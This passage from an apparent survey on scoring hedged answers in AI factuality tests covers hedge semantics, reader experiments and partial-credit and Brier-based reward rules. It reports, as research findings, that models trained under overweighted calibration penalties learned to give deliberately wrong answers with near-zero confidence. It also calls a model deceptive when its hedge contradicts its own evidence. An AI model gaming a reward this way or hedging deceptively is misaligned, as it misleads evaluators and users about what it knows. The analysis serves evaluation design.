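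A harder problem for the changed-content position is that almost any "possibly X" can pass as true. Verifiers face the same problem when an extractor keeps the hedge. A scorer could require that the evidence leave X open, but it is unclear whose evidence counts. Van Elswyk assumes that it is at least partly the speaker's. A language model may have been trained on a page naming KVOS-TV and be unable to recall it, and it is unclear whether that page is part of the model's evidence. Checking the hedged content therefore works much better for stated probabilities, which a scorer can test over many claims, than for a bare "possibly".

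### Hard cases

The positions diverge most on answers where the hedge is very weak, very general or out of place.

| Reply | Strict | Confident-error | Abstention | Changed content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "95% sure", and wrong | Error | Depends on the cut-off for "confident" | Abstention | One miss cannot refute it |
| Wrong drug dose after "I think" | Error | Not a hallucination if the doubt is real | Abstention | True if it reports a real belief |
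| Three hedged candidates, one right | Two of three wrong | Not a hallucination if the doubt is real | Abstention | All three can be true |
| Flat falsehood, then a general disclaimer | Error | Hallucination | Error | False |
| "I think" before a fact the model knows | Correct | No error | Abstention, or correct if only false hedged answers count as abstentions | True but misleading |

The answer given at 95% is a problem for any position that sorts replies into two categories. It can't sensibly be called an abstention, since the model all but vouched for it. If any number below 100% excuses an error, a model can write "99% sure" on everything and never be marked as hallucinating. A cut-off at, say, 90% would treat answers at 89% and 91% as different in kind. The changed-content position is right that one miss proves little, because a perfectly calibrated speaker who makes 20 independent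 claims at 95% will get at least one wrong 64% of the time. Thirty misses in 100 such claims, however, would be strong evidence of overconfidence. The penalty should therefore grow with the stated confidence, so that a miss at 95% receives a larger penalty than a miss at 60%.

The case for strict grading looks strongest when a false claim is dangerous. Suppose a model writes, "I think the daily maximum for paracetamol is 8 grams, but I'm not sure." The usual maximum for adults is 4 grams. Unlike "I don't know", this reply could cause an overdose, so giving both the same mark would be perverse. A defender of the confident-error position can answer that the hedge at least tells the reader to check, and that a flat "8 grams" would be worse. How far readers heed such warnings is an empirical question. But a hedge does not excuse guessing at a dose. A pharmacist who guessed and honestly said so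 would satisfy van Elswyk's norm but still be negligent, because they should have looked it up. A test of medical answers can penalize all wrong doses more heavily than other errors, and still penalize the unhedged ones most.

When a model names several candidates, the score can depend on how it joins them. "It was KVOS-TV, KING-TV or KOMO-TV" is a single true claim, and it is informative because it rules out every other station. "Possibly KVOS-TV, possibly KING-TV, possibly KOMO-TV" makes three claims, and a claim-by-claim scorer under the strict position would mark two of them wrong. Under the changed-content position, all three can be true, but so can every claim in a similarly hedged list of 50 stations, which would tell the reader almost nothing. Asking for a probability on each candidate solves most of this problem. Only one station can have shown the debut, so the probabilities should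 not add up to more than 100%. If a model assigns 80% to each of the three, a scorer can detect the contradiction without knowing the answer.

The positions agree, or should, only that a disclaimer does not excuse a false claim. "It debuted on KING-TV. AI can make mistakes, so please verify important information" states the station without a hedge and then says something about AI in general. Van Elswyk distinguishes hedges from prefaces such as "Don't hold me to this, but...", which try to reduce the speaker's responsibility without signaling a weaker grasp of the fact. A standing disclaimer does the same. A specific disavowal, such as "It debuted on KING-TV, but I don't know that it did", is no better, because it has the same jarring form as the sentence about Jane. A grader that looks only for an explicit expression of uncertainty somewhere in the reply could still mistake either one for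 a hedge, so its instructions should require the uncertainty to be about the claim it is meant to excuse.

In the last case, the hedged claim is true. A model that reliably gives the capital of France writes "I think it's Paris". Strict grading gives full credit, and van Elswyk's norm permits the statement too, since anyone who knows something also thinks it. But the hedge suggests that the speaker does not know, and van Elswyk points out that it gives the hearer grounds only for a weaker belief than the speaker could have supported. If a model often hedges answers it reliably gets right, its hedges no longer help readers decide which answers to check. It is worse for a model to write "I think it was KING-TV" when its own evidence clearly points to KVOS-TV. This is deceptive, and on van Elswyk's account the hedge does not excuse it. To tell that reply from an honest mistake, a scorer needs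 the text, the reference answer and some measure of the model's own uncertainty, such as how often it gives the same answer when asked again.

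## How readers understand hedges and act on them

A lighter penalty for hedged errors makes sense only if readers can tell from a hedge roughly how much doubt to have, and then act on that doubt. Intelligence analysts studied how people understand hedges long before language models existed. More recent experiments measure how much hedges change what people do with a chatbot's answer.

### What people mean by "probably" and "possibly"

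In March 1951, US intelligence agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year should be considered "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls that a State Department official then asked what odds the agencies had in mind. Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, put them at about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This surprised the official, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all approved the sentence, and found that their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

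Kent responded with a table that gave each phrase a range. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take 6 points, "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12, and "probably not" meant 30%, give or take 10. Kent put "we believe" in the same band as "probable". He reserved "possible" for events to which nobody could attach odds, and wanted analysts to stop strengthening it with words like "serious". If "possibly" is used this way, a scorer has no number to check in "possibly KING-TV". Some colleagues objected that the table gave ordinary language false precision, and Kent gave up hope of printing it in every estimate.

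David Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers in the same period. Respondents gave a percentage for each of 41 expressions, or marked it "Not Applicable" if they thought no number fit. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of answers fell within 10 percentage points of the most common one.

| Expression | Most common answer | Analysts within 10 points of it |
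|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% |
| Likely | 70% | 83% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% |
| Might | 50% | 66% |
| Believe | 70% | 55% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% |

The analysts agreed well on what "probably" meant, but not on "possibly" or "believe". Wark recorded a range as its midpoint, so the 50% for "possibly" does not distinguish analysts who meant an even chance from those who thought the word covered anything from 10% to 90%. For "reportedly", "seems" and "feel", at least a fifth of respondents rejected any number.

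The policy officers, who read the estimates, also tended to give lower figures than the analysts who wrote them. For "highly likely", the most common answers were 80% and 90%. Agreement was lower when a sentence combined hedges. When a sentence began "We believe" and then included "a possibility", only 43% of analysts came within 10 points of the most common answer.

The analysts in Wark's study disagreed widely about "we believe". Wark did not test "I think", but Kent wanted readers to treat "we think" like "we believe". The analysts all worked in one profession, and some had seen Kent's table, so the general public may well disagree more.

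### Turning phrases into numbers

A scorer who wants to treat "probably" and "possibly" differently needs a number for each. Asking people, as Wark did, is slow when a test contains thousands of replies, so evaluators often ask a language model to estimate how a reader would interpret the wording. Yona and colleagues did this in 2024 for their decisiveness score, the probability a reader would give a claim based only on the reply's wording. The unhedged reply "It debuted on KING-TV" scores close to 1, and "I think it debuted on KING-TV" scores lower.

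A single number hides disagreement, however. If half of readers take "possibly" to mean 20% and half take it to mean 80%, the average is 50%, which none of them had in mind. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, therefore give each phrase a distribution. They build their lexicon in five steps:

1. They collect hedging phrases from three language models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash.
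2. A fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, rewrites a set of statements to include each phrase. Nobody could verify these statements, so a rater has only the wording to go on.
3. Several other models rate how confident each rewritten statement sounds, and each of them does so three times.
4. Yeh and colleagues fit a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the range from 0 to 1, to all the ratings for a phrase.
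5. They store the phrase with the two parameters of its curve, α and β, and repeat the process for the next phrase.

The mean of the curve is α/(α + β), and the sum α + β, called the concentration, shows how closely the ratings agree. Suppose one phrase has α = 60 and β = 20, and another has α = 6 and β = 2. Both have a mean of 75%, but the standard deviation is about 5 points for the first and 14 for the second. A scorer could reasonably treat the first phrase as meaning 75%, but the ratings of the second vary too much for that.

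The system also uses the lexicon in reverse, to turn a confidence level into a phrase. If an answer should convey 70% confidence, the system shortlists phrases with means near 70%, picks those whose curves are closest in shape to the target curve, and has another model rewrite the answer with them.

This lexicon uses ratings from language models in place of human readers, and three ratings from one model may agree more closely than three people would. A phrase could then get a narrow curve even if human readers disagree about it as much as Wark's analysts did about "possibly". Using unverifiable statements isolates the effect of the wording, but real readers also know something about the subject and may discount "probably" more in a claim that already sounds unlikely.

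### Whether a model's own hedges keep their meaning

Even if readers agreed on what "probably" means, a model might not use it consistently. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* uses 13 models and 11 datasets to test whether a model's "perhaps" means roughly the same thing each time, without assuming that it means what a person's does.

To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, the researchers asked it the same question several more times and counted the share of new replies that did not contradict the sentence. The average over all sentences containing "perhaps" is the model's internal confidence for that word. They then tested how well this average predicted the model's confidence on new questions. On questions from the same dataset, the prediction was off by 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. On other datasets, it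 was off by 12 to 29 points, and GPT-5's error rose from 11 points to 26.

The order of the hedges seemed more stable, in large part because the ranking included unhedged sentences as if "no hedge" were a kind of hedge. For 11 of the 13 models, the average rank correlation between datasets was at least 0.68, where 1 means an identical order. Leaving out the unhedged sentences reduced the correlation from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it hardly changed for the small Qwen3-1.7B. So there is better reason for a test to treat "I think" differently from an unhedged claim than to treat "probably" differently from "possibly".

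For ten of the models, the confidence behind a hedge also rose noticeably on datasets where the model was more accurate. "I think" therefore tends to come with more confidence in an answer about an easy subject than in one about a hard subject. A test that converts phrases into numbers should fit the conversion separately for each model and subject, or ask the model for a percentage instead.

### Whether readers heed "I'm not sure, but"

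Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, ran an experiment in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of the eight. Of those three groups, the control group saw no hedges, while the other two saw hedges at the start of a randomly chosen half of the answers. One group's hedges were in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and the other's were in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). All participants could search the web.

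People in the first-person group gave the same answer as the AI 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% in the control group, and they were more accurate (72.8% compared with 63.9%). The general wording had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. People who worked without AI were the most accurate, at 74.2%, which is less surprising given that the AI was wrong half the time.

The most useful results for scoring are those reported separately for the AI's right and wrong answers. This table shows how often people's final answer matched the one the AI gave, or would have given.

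| Group | AI wrong, flat | AI wrong, hedged | AI right, flat | AI right, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges | 56.4% | 48.0% | 92.2% | 89.2% |
| General hedges | 67.2% | 52.0% | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| No AI | 35.3% | 35.3% | 77.9% | 77.9% |

About half of people still ended up with the wrong answer after a hedge, compared with about a third of those who had no AI. The general hedge had the larger effect on the answers it was attached to, but the first-person group did better overall, possibly because first-person hedges made people warier of the whole system. People in that group adopted 56.4% of the wrong answers stated without a hedge, against 67.0% in the control group. They also said they were less willing to use the system (2.91 against 3.25 on a five-point scale).

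Hedges led some people to search the web themselves. In the first-person group, the share who said they had based their answer on their own web search rose from 23.0% after an unhedged answer to 34.1% after a hedged one. When Kim and colleagues asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 102 of the 186 people who had seen hedges said that it could not answer the question well, for example because its sources conflicted. A few thought that it was trying to avoid liability or seem more human. People who interpret a hedge that way have less reason to check the answer.

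*Relying on the Unreliable*, an earlier paper that also examined preference data, found that people relied heavily on a model's answers whether or not the wording expressed certainty.

### The gap between the model's confidence and the reader's

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured belief rather than reliance. Its 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Some participants saw the model's ordinary explanations, and others saw explanations of three lengths that the model had written to sound "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure".

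People gave their highest estimates after "I am sure", lower ones after "I am somewhat sure", and clearly lower ones still after "I am not sure". To simulate a model that hedges when it should, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings for which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. The table gives the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) and then the AUROC.

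| Model | Model's own confidence | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, matched hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 / 0.75 | 0.26 / 0.59 | 0.15 / 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 / 0.75 | 0.29 / 0.60 | 0.23 / 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 / 0.78 | 0.17 / 0.59 | 0.11 / 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal confidence separated them fairly well. Hedges matched to that confidence closed between about a third and two thirds of the gap between readers and models, depending on the model. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Steyvers and colleagues chose the cut-offs between the three levels to get good results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUROC for GPT-3.5 was 0.65, compared with 0.59 for ordinary explanations.

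Matched hedges helped participants judge the model's answers but did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Participants could tell that the model was probably wrong but did not know the right answer. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Hedges did improve participants' answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment, probably because those participants could search the web.

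People also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare answer, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A hedge may therefore lower a reader's trust less when a long, fluent argument follows it than when it stands alone.

### A large test of confidence indicators

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment and found the smallest effect. For *When Should I Trust This?*, they interviewed eight chatbot users, surveyed 1,000 more and then ran the experiment with 5,151 people, all in the United States.

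The interviewees wanted chatbots to show their confidence, but disagreed about what "85% confident" would mean. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Percentages avoid the vagueness of "probably", but readers may still misunderstand them.

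In the survey, 79% of respondents considered it important to know when a chatbot is unsure about health questions, compared with 59% for everyday matters such as recipes and 42% for games and role-play. Yet asking the chatbot about its confidence was among the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched the web or looked at the chatbot's sources.

Each participant in the experiment saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some saw a correct answer and others a wrong one. Most also saw a sign of high or low confidence, which was a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence, such as one advising the user to double-check because few sources agreed. On a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), participants rated high-confidence answers 3.77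 on average and low-confidence answers 3.62.

The 0.15-point difference is statistically clear but tiny. Warren and colleagues found no reliable difference among the four formats and no sign that the effect depended on the subject. People rated the medical answers a little lower than the others, whatever the indicator showed.

The design may understate the effect of hedges. Participants had nothing at stake and no decision to make. They also saw only one answer, so they couldn't compare it with an unhedged or more confident one, whereas participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues repeatedly saw all three levels of confidence. Still, people often ask a chatbot one question and read one answer, and the experiment suggests that a single warning may have little effect on them.

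Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the confidence indicator had little effect on their final opinion of the chatbot. Trust fell by about 1.4 points on a five-point scale after a wrong answer, and Warren and colleagues report that the drop was larger if the chatbot had shown high confidence.

Trust is a poor guide to how a system should express doubt. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, showed 148 people AI answers in which doubtful details were highlighted, removed or replaced with vaguer ones, such as "another country" for "Paris". People trusted the system more when it removed or blurred the details than when it highlighted them. A developer who optimized for trust would therefore hide the doubtful claim, even when a reader could have used it as a lead.

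### How much lighter the penalty should be

The results from Kim and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much a hedge reduces the harm of a wrong answer. If an abstention scores zero, the harm of a wrong answer is the number of extra people it misleads, beyond those who would have gone wrong without it. For first-person hedges, the harm of a hedged error relative to a flat one is

(48.0 − 35.3) / (56.4 − 35.3) ≈ 0.60,

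and for general hedges it is about 0.52. Using the control group, which saw no hedges at all, as the baseline for flat errors gives 0.40 and 0.53. A hedged error therefore did about half as much harm as a flat one, and a penalty about half as large would be fair.

By the same calculation, hedging also reduces the benefit of right answers. A right answer kept about 79% of its benefit over having no AI when it had a first-person hedge, but only about 31% when it had a general one. A scorer who halves the penalty for hedged errors should therefore also give less credit for hedged right answers.

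These ratios could easily be fairly inaccurate, because they come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions in which the hedges were unrelated to whether the answer was right. People without AI are also only a stand-in for people who receive "I don't know". But the other experiments give no reason to go beyond half. Hedges improved people's judgments but not their answers in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, and barely changed judgments in the experiment by Warren and colleagues. None of these results support treating a hedged false claim as an abstention.

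The reduction should depend on the wording. "Almost certainly" should get hardly any, since people read it as about 90%. Most readers understand "probably" in much the same way, so a scorer can set a reduction for it. "Possibly" expresses more doubt, but readers disagree so widely about how much that a precise figure would be arbitrary.

These experiments don't justify a larger reduction for medical questions. People say they care more about a chatbot's doubts when the question is about their health, but the uncertainty indicators in the large experiment affected them no more on the drug question than on the houseplant question. A wrong dose can also do far more damage than wrong advice about a houseplant.

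How much a hedge should reduce the penalty for an error probably depends most on the reader's situation. Halving the penalty is reasonable for someone who can look up the answer and has a couple of minutes to do it, like the participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment. It is too generous for someone who has no other source or who only glances at the reply. When software drops the hedge before using the claim, the hedge has no effect, so a test of models that supply facts to other programs should penalize hedged and flat errors equally.

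## Rules that give hedged claims partial credit

If a hedged error does about half the harm of an unhedged one, it should get a smaller penalty. But a scorer has to choose that penalty together with the credit for hedged correct answers, because both affect when a model gains by hedging.

### A table of five scores

The simplest partial-credit rule is a fixed table. A flat right answer scores 1, a flat wrong answer scores −L and an abstention scores 0. A hedged answer scores a if it is right and −b if it is wrong. For an answer with probability p of being right, the average scores are:

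- flat: p − (1 − p)L
- hedged: ap − (1 − p)b
- abstention: 0

A correct hedged claim has to earn less than a correct flat one. If both earned full credit (a = 1) and hedging only reduced the penalty for wrong claims from L to b, hedging would score (1 − p)(L − b) more than answering flatly. This difference is above zero whenever there is any chance of error, so the model would hedge everything.

With a below 1, hedging beats abstaining if

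p > b / (a + b),

and answering flatly beats hedging if

p > (L − b) / ((1 − a) + (L − b)).

Hedging is the best choice between these two thresholds. This band exists only if b is less than aL, which means a hedge must reduce the penalty by a larger proportion than the credit. If a hedge halves both, there is no band, because its expected score is always half that of a flat answer. The model then does better to answer flatly when the expected score is positive and to abstain when it is negative.

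With L = 1, a = 0.5 and b = 0.25, the band runs from 1/3 to 0.6.

| Chance of being right | Flat | Hedged | Abstention | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.60 | −0.10 | 0 | Abstain |
| 40% | −0.20 | 0.05 | 0 | Hedge |
| 50% | 0 | 0.125 | 0 | Hedge |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0 | Answer flatly |

A model that is 40% sure of KVOS-TV should abstain under strict grading with the same L, but under this table it gains slightly by giving that answer with a hedge. The model in the earlier 100-question example, which hedged on 30 questions, scores 43.75 here. It would have scored 40 if it had either stated those 30 answers without a hedge or abstained on them.

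The table also gives the hedge a meaning. If a model is given these scores, or trained on them, "I think" should signal a probability between 33% and 60%, because hedging has the best expected score in that range. A designer can also choose the scores to fit a desired meaning. With L = 3, a = 0.8 and b = 1.2, the range is 60% to 90%, which is close to how readers understand "probably". However, the range always contains the abstention threshold, L/(1 + L). With L = 1 that threshold is 50%, so no single hedge can be reserved for answers between 60% and 90%.

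Models that were never given such a table hedge in roughly the right places on average, but not often enough. In *Wrong with Confidence*, hedged answers were right 36.0% of the time, just inside the 33–60% band. These answers would average 0.02 under the table, compared with −0.28 if the models had not hedged. But 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge.

A single credit level also fits some hedges better than others. When the system in *Don't Pick a Winner* ran on Llama, its answers hedged with "I believe" or "likely" were right 51.2% of the time, and those hedged with "not sure" or "possibly" were right 30.0% of the time. Under the scoring in the table, answers with the stronger phrases earn 0.13 points on average and those with the weaker ones earn −0.03, slightly less than an abstention.

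### Several levels of certainty

University teachers have used scoring tables with more than one certainty level for decades. *Using certainty-based marking*, a guide for the course software Moodle, describes a scheme that Tony Gardner-Medwin developed at University College London. Students answer each question and choose one of three certainty levels.

| Certainty level | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | Best choice when the chance of being right is |
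|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Below 67% |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 67–80% |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | Above 80% |

The guide defines the levels only by their marks and avoids words such as "sure" because they "mean different things to different people". Students can work out from the marks that level 2 is for answers they consider 67–80% likely to be right.

*Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) examined 17 medical exams, each with 250 to 300 true-or-false questions and more than 300 students. If an exam measures ability well, students' scores on the odd-numbered questions should predict their scores on the even-numbered ones. The correlation between the two halves was 0.859 with certainty-based marks and 0.814 with a plain count of right answers. Among the bottom third of each class, where pass-or-fail decisions are made, the correlations were 0.560 and 0.428 respectively.

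Certainty-based marks on one half predicted the plain count on the other half slightly better than the plain count on the first half did, so students' confidence was informative about what they knew. However, these students had practised with the scheme, and the analysis raised scores by an average of 1.2% for those who had misjudged their certainty.

The scheme would need one change to suit a factuality test. A wrong answer at level 1 carries no penalty, so a student always gains by guessing. This does little harm in an exam, where nobody relies on the answers, but it would teach a chatbot to offer a hedged guess instead of ever saying "I don't know". The five-score table has the same problem when b is zero, because the threshold b/(a + b) is then zero.

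Moodle also advises against using the scheme for questions that need several responses, since a student may be sure of one part and not another. Long answers have the same problem, so a scorer has to apply the table to each claim separately.

### Scoring a stated probability

Every extra level in a table needs its own pair of scores. If a model outputs a probability, or a scorer converts its hedge into one, a single formula can cover every level.

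Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the squared gap between the stated probability q and the outcome, so the penalty is (1 − q)² for a true claim and q² for a false one. The logarithmic score is −ln q for a true claim and −ln(1 − q) for a false one. Lower scores are better under both rules.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a speaker gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. If that probability is p, the average Brier penalty is

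p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on q, and (q − p)² is smallest when q equals p. For the logarithmic score, the average penalty is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), so the penalty falls until q reaches p and then rises.

Some natural-looking formulas reward a model for exaggerating its confidence. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), a model that was 60% sure would have an expected penalty of 0.48 if it said so and 0.40 if it claimed to be certain.

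| Stated probability | Brier, claim true | Brier, claim false | Logarithmic, claim true | Logarithmic, claim false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

The Brier and logarithmic rules both penalize a false claim made with 90% confidence more than twice as heavily as one made with 60% confidence. They differ much more as confidence approaches 100%. Between 90% and 99%, the Brier penalty for a false claim rises only from 0.81 to 0.98, while the logarithmic penalty doubles from 2.30 to 4.61. At 100%, the Brier penalty is 1 and the logarithmic penalty is infinite, so a single false claim stated with certainty would make a model's average logarithmic penalty infinite, even over thousands of questions.

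The logarithmic score therefore suits uses where confident errors are intolerable, but it is sensitive to grading mistakes. If a reference answer is wrong, a model can receive an enormous penalty for a confident correct answer. Testers can limit this penalty by restricting stated probabilities to a range such as 1% to 99%. The Brier score needs no such restriction, but it barely rewards a model for distinguishing 95% from 99%.

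### Rewarding correct answers as well as honest confidence

Neither rule rewards a model for knowing the answer. A model that deliberately names the wrong station and states 0% confidence gets a perfect score, while an honest answer at 60% confidence has an average Brier penalty of 0.24. This matters little if testers report accuracy separately, but it is a serious problem in training. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a small Qwen model was trained on either rule alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero on every dataset.

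*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by giving 1 point for a right answer and then subtracting the Brier penalty. A right answer stated at confidence q scores 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one scores −q². At 60% confidence, the scores are 0.84 and −0.36. The average score is still highest when the stated confidence equals p, the probability that the answer is right. That highest average is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

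This reward works like the five-score table with a hedge for every level of confidence. At 100% it gives 1 or −1, so L is 1. If the model could state only 0%, 50% or 100%, a would be 0.75 and b would be 0.25. Stating 50% would then be the best choice for any answer with a 25% to 75% chance of being right.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. The table compares the result with ordinary training, which rewards only right answers.

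| Training reward | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right answers minus Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model became much better calibrated and lost almost no accuracy. The calibration gain was smaller on other datasets. Discrimination also improved, with AUROC on HotpotQA rising from 0.50 to 0.69.

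Tan and colleagues show that if the Brier penalty counts twice as much as correctness, the average reward for an honest answer is p(2p − 1), where p is the probability that the answer is correct. This is negative when p is below 50%, so on a hard question the model does better to give a wrong answer on purpose and report almost no confidence. With a full-strength logarithmic penalty, this happens when p is below about 65%. The table shows the trained model's accuracy on a version of HotpotQA in which some of the documents were missing.

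| Training reward | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Minus Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Minus double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Minus logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Under the double Brier penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. Some models ended up replying "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The double penalty made almost no difference on one set of math problems but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another. The shape of the logarithmic penalty was not the problem, since the penalty was safe once Tan and colleagues divided it by about 5.3.

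Damani and colleagues' reward has a drawback for anyone who wants models to abstain. Because the expected reward, p², is never negative, a model that is 10% sure gains a little by naming a station at 10% confidence instead of saying "I don't know". A scorer could prevent this by subtracting a fixed penalty from every attempted answer. A penalty of 0.09 points would make answering worthwhile only above 30% confidence, without changing the best confidence to report.

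More recent work keeps the Brier term but changes where the confidence comes from. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning as well as its confidence in the final answer.

### Partial credit in long answers

An early approach to long answers was to take hedged claims out of the accuracy score and grade them separately. *LoGU* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines factual accuracy as the share of unhedged claims that the evidence supports. A second measure, uncertain accuracy, is the share of expressions of uncertainty that are justified. Each uncertain claim is turned into a short question for the model, and the uncertainty counts as justified if the model answers wrongly.

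One study trained models on answers in which expressions of doubt replaced false claims, then on pairs contrasting well-placed doubt with misplaced doubt. For biographies by Llama 3 8B, factual accuracy rose from 51.9% to 71.4%, and the average number of false claims stated without doubt fell from 20.4 to 4.8. Uncertain accuracy, the share of the model's doubts that concerned facts it could not state correctly when asked, was 70.9% on biographies but only 47.5% on LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics.

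LoGU's typical revision replaces a birth date with "I am not sure when [a person] was born". This is an abstention rather than a hedged claim, because the reader gets no date to check. Much of the improvement in factual accuracy therefore comes from leaving out false details. The two measures also can't be used to score the date in "I think it was 1974", because factual accuracy ignores the claim and uncertain accuracy gives credit for the doubt whether or not 1974 is right.

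*LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to keep the details in its answer and write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A logarithmic reward compares that score with a fact-checker's rating of the sentence. On biographies by Llama 3 8B, the average Brier score was 0.101, versus 0.209 for the untrained model and 0.200 for LUQ, a method that compares several sampled answers. LoVeC was also about 20 times faster than LUQ because it needs only one answer. The logarithmic reward produced better calibration than rewards based on the plain or squared difference between the score and the rating.

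Under Zhang and colleagues' confidence reward, hallucination "is not penalized as generation errors", provided that the model gives the false sentence a low score. The same incentive made accuracy collapse in Tan and colleagues' experiments, yet Zhang and colleagues found that answers stayed about as long and as accurate as before. Their full reward also covers informativeness, and their training method discourages the model from drifting far from its original behavior, which may explain the difference. Another limitation is that the model scores whole sentences, so a sentence with the right date and the wrong station gets one score for both.

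*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) scores individual claims and trains confidence and accuracy in separate stages. In the accuracy stage, each right claim earns 1 − ε and each wrong one loses ε, where ε is a small fixed penalty that discourages padding. A claim is therefore worth including if its chance of being right is above ε. This stage is strict grading because the confidence the model attaches to a claim doesn't affect its score.

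GAMUT, the benchmark in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, gives half credit for imprecision rather than doubt, for example when an answer names a plant's genus correctly but not its species. Its double penalty for contradictions is meant to rank an answer that omits a point above one that gets it wrong.

Under GAMUT, an answer that meets six requirements and misses four scores 0.60. Adding one of the missing points raises the score to 0.70 if the point is correct, but lowers it to 0.36 if the point contradicts the reference. Adding it raises the expected score only if the model is more than about 70% confident. A vague version that is certain to earn half credit raises the score to 0.65, so the precise version has a higher expected score only above about 85% confidence. GAMUT therefore encourages models to give the genus when they are unsure of the species. It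 gives them no comparable reason to write "possibly" before the species, although that could be more useful to a reader who can check the species in a field guide.

### Choosing the penalty and the credit

L is the number of right answers needed to make up for one unhedged error, so it should reflect how much harm errors do. Even errors about the same fact can differ in how much harm they do. For example, overstating an elevator's capacity is more dangerous than understating it.

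Models can score badly under a high penalty L even when they know the scoring rule. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues told four leading models the rule and tested them on SimpleQA with L set to 0, 1, 3 and 9. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

The credit levels should depend on how hedges affect readers. In Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, wrong answers with a first-person hedge did about 60% as much harm as unhedged ones, and right answers did about 79% as much good. Setting b to 0.6L and a to 0.79 satisfies the condition b < aL. With L = 1, hedging is then the best choice when the probability of being correct is between 43% and 66%. The general wording left 52% of the harm and only 31% of the benefit, so b would exceed aL for any L, and that hedge would never be the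 best choice. These rough figures suggest that some hedges remove more benefit than harm.

The meaning of a hedge changes with L. With L = 9, a = 0.5 and b = 1.5, the band runs from 75% to 94%, compared with 33% to 60% in the earlier example. A model that learned to say "I think" on everyday questions would say it on a medical test about answers that are far too doubtful. A tester can avoid this by stating the scoring table in the question or by asking for percentages, whose meaning stays the same.

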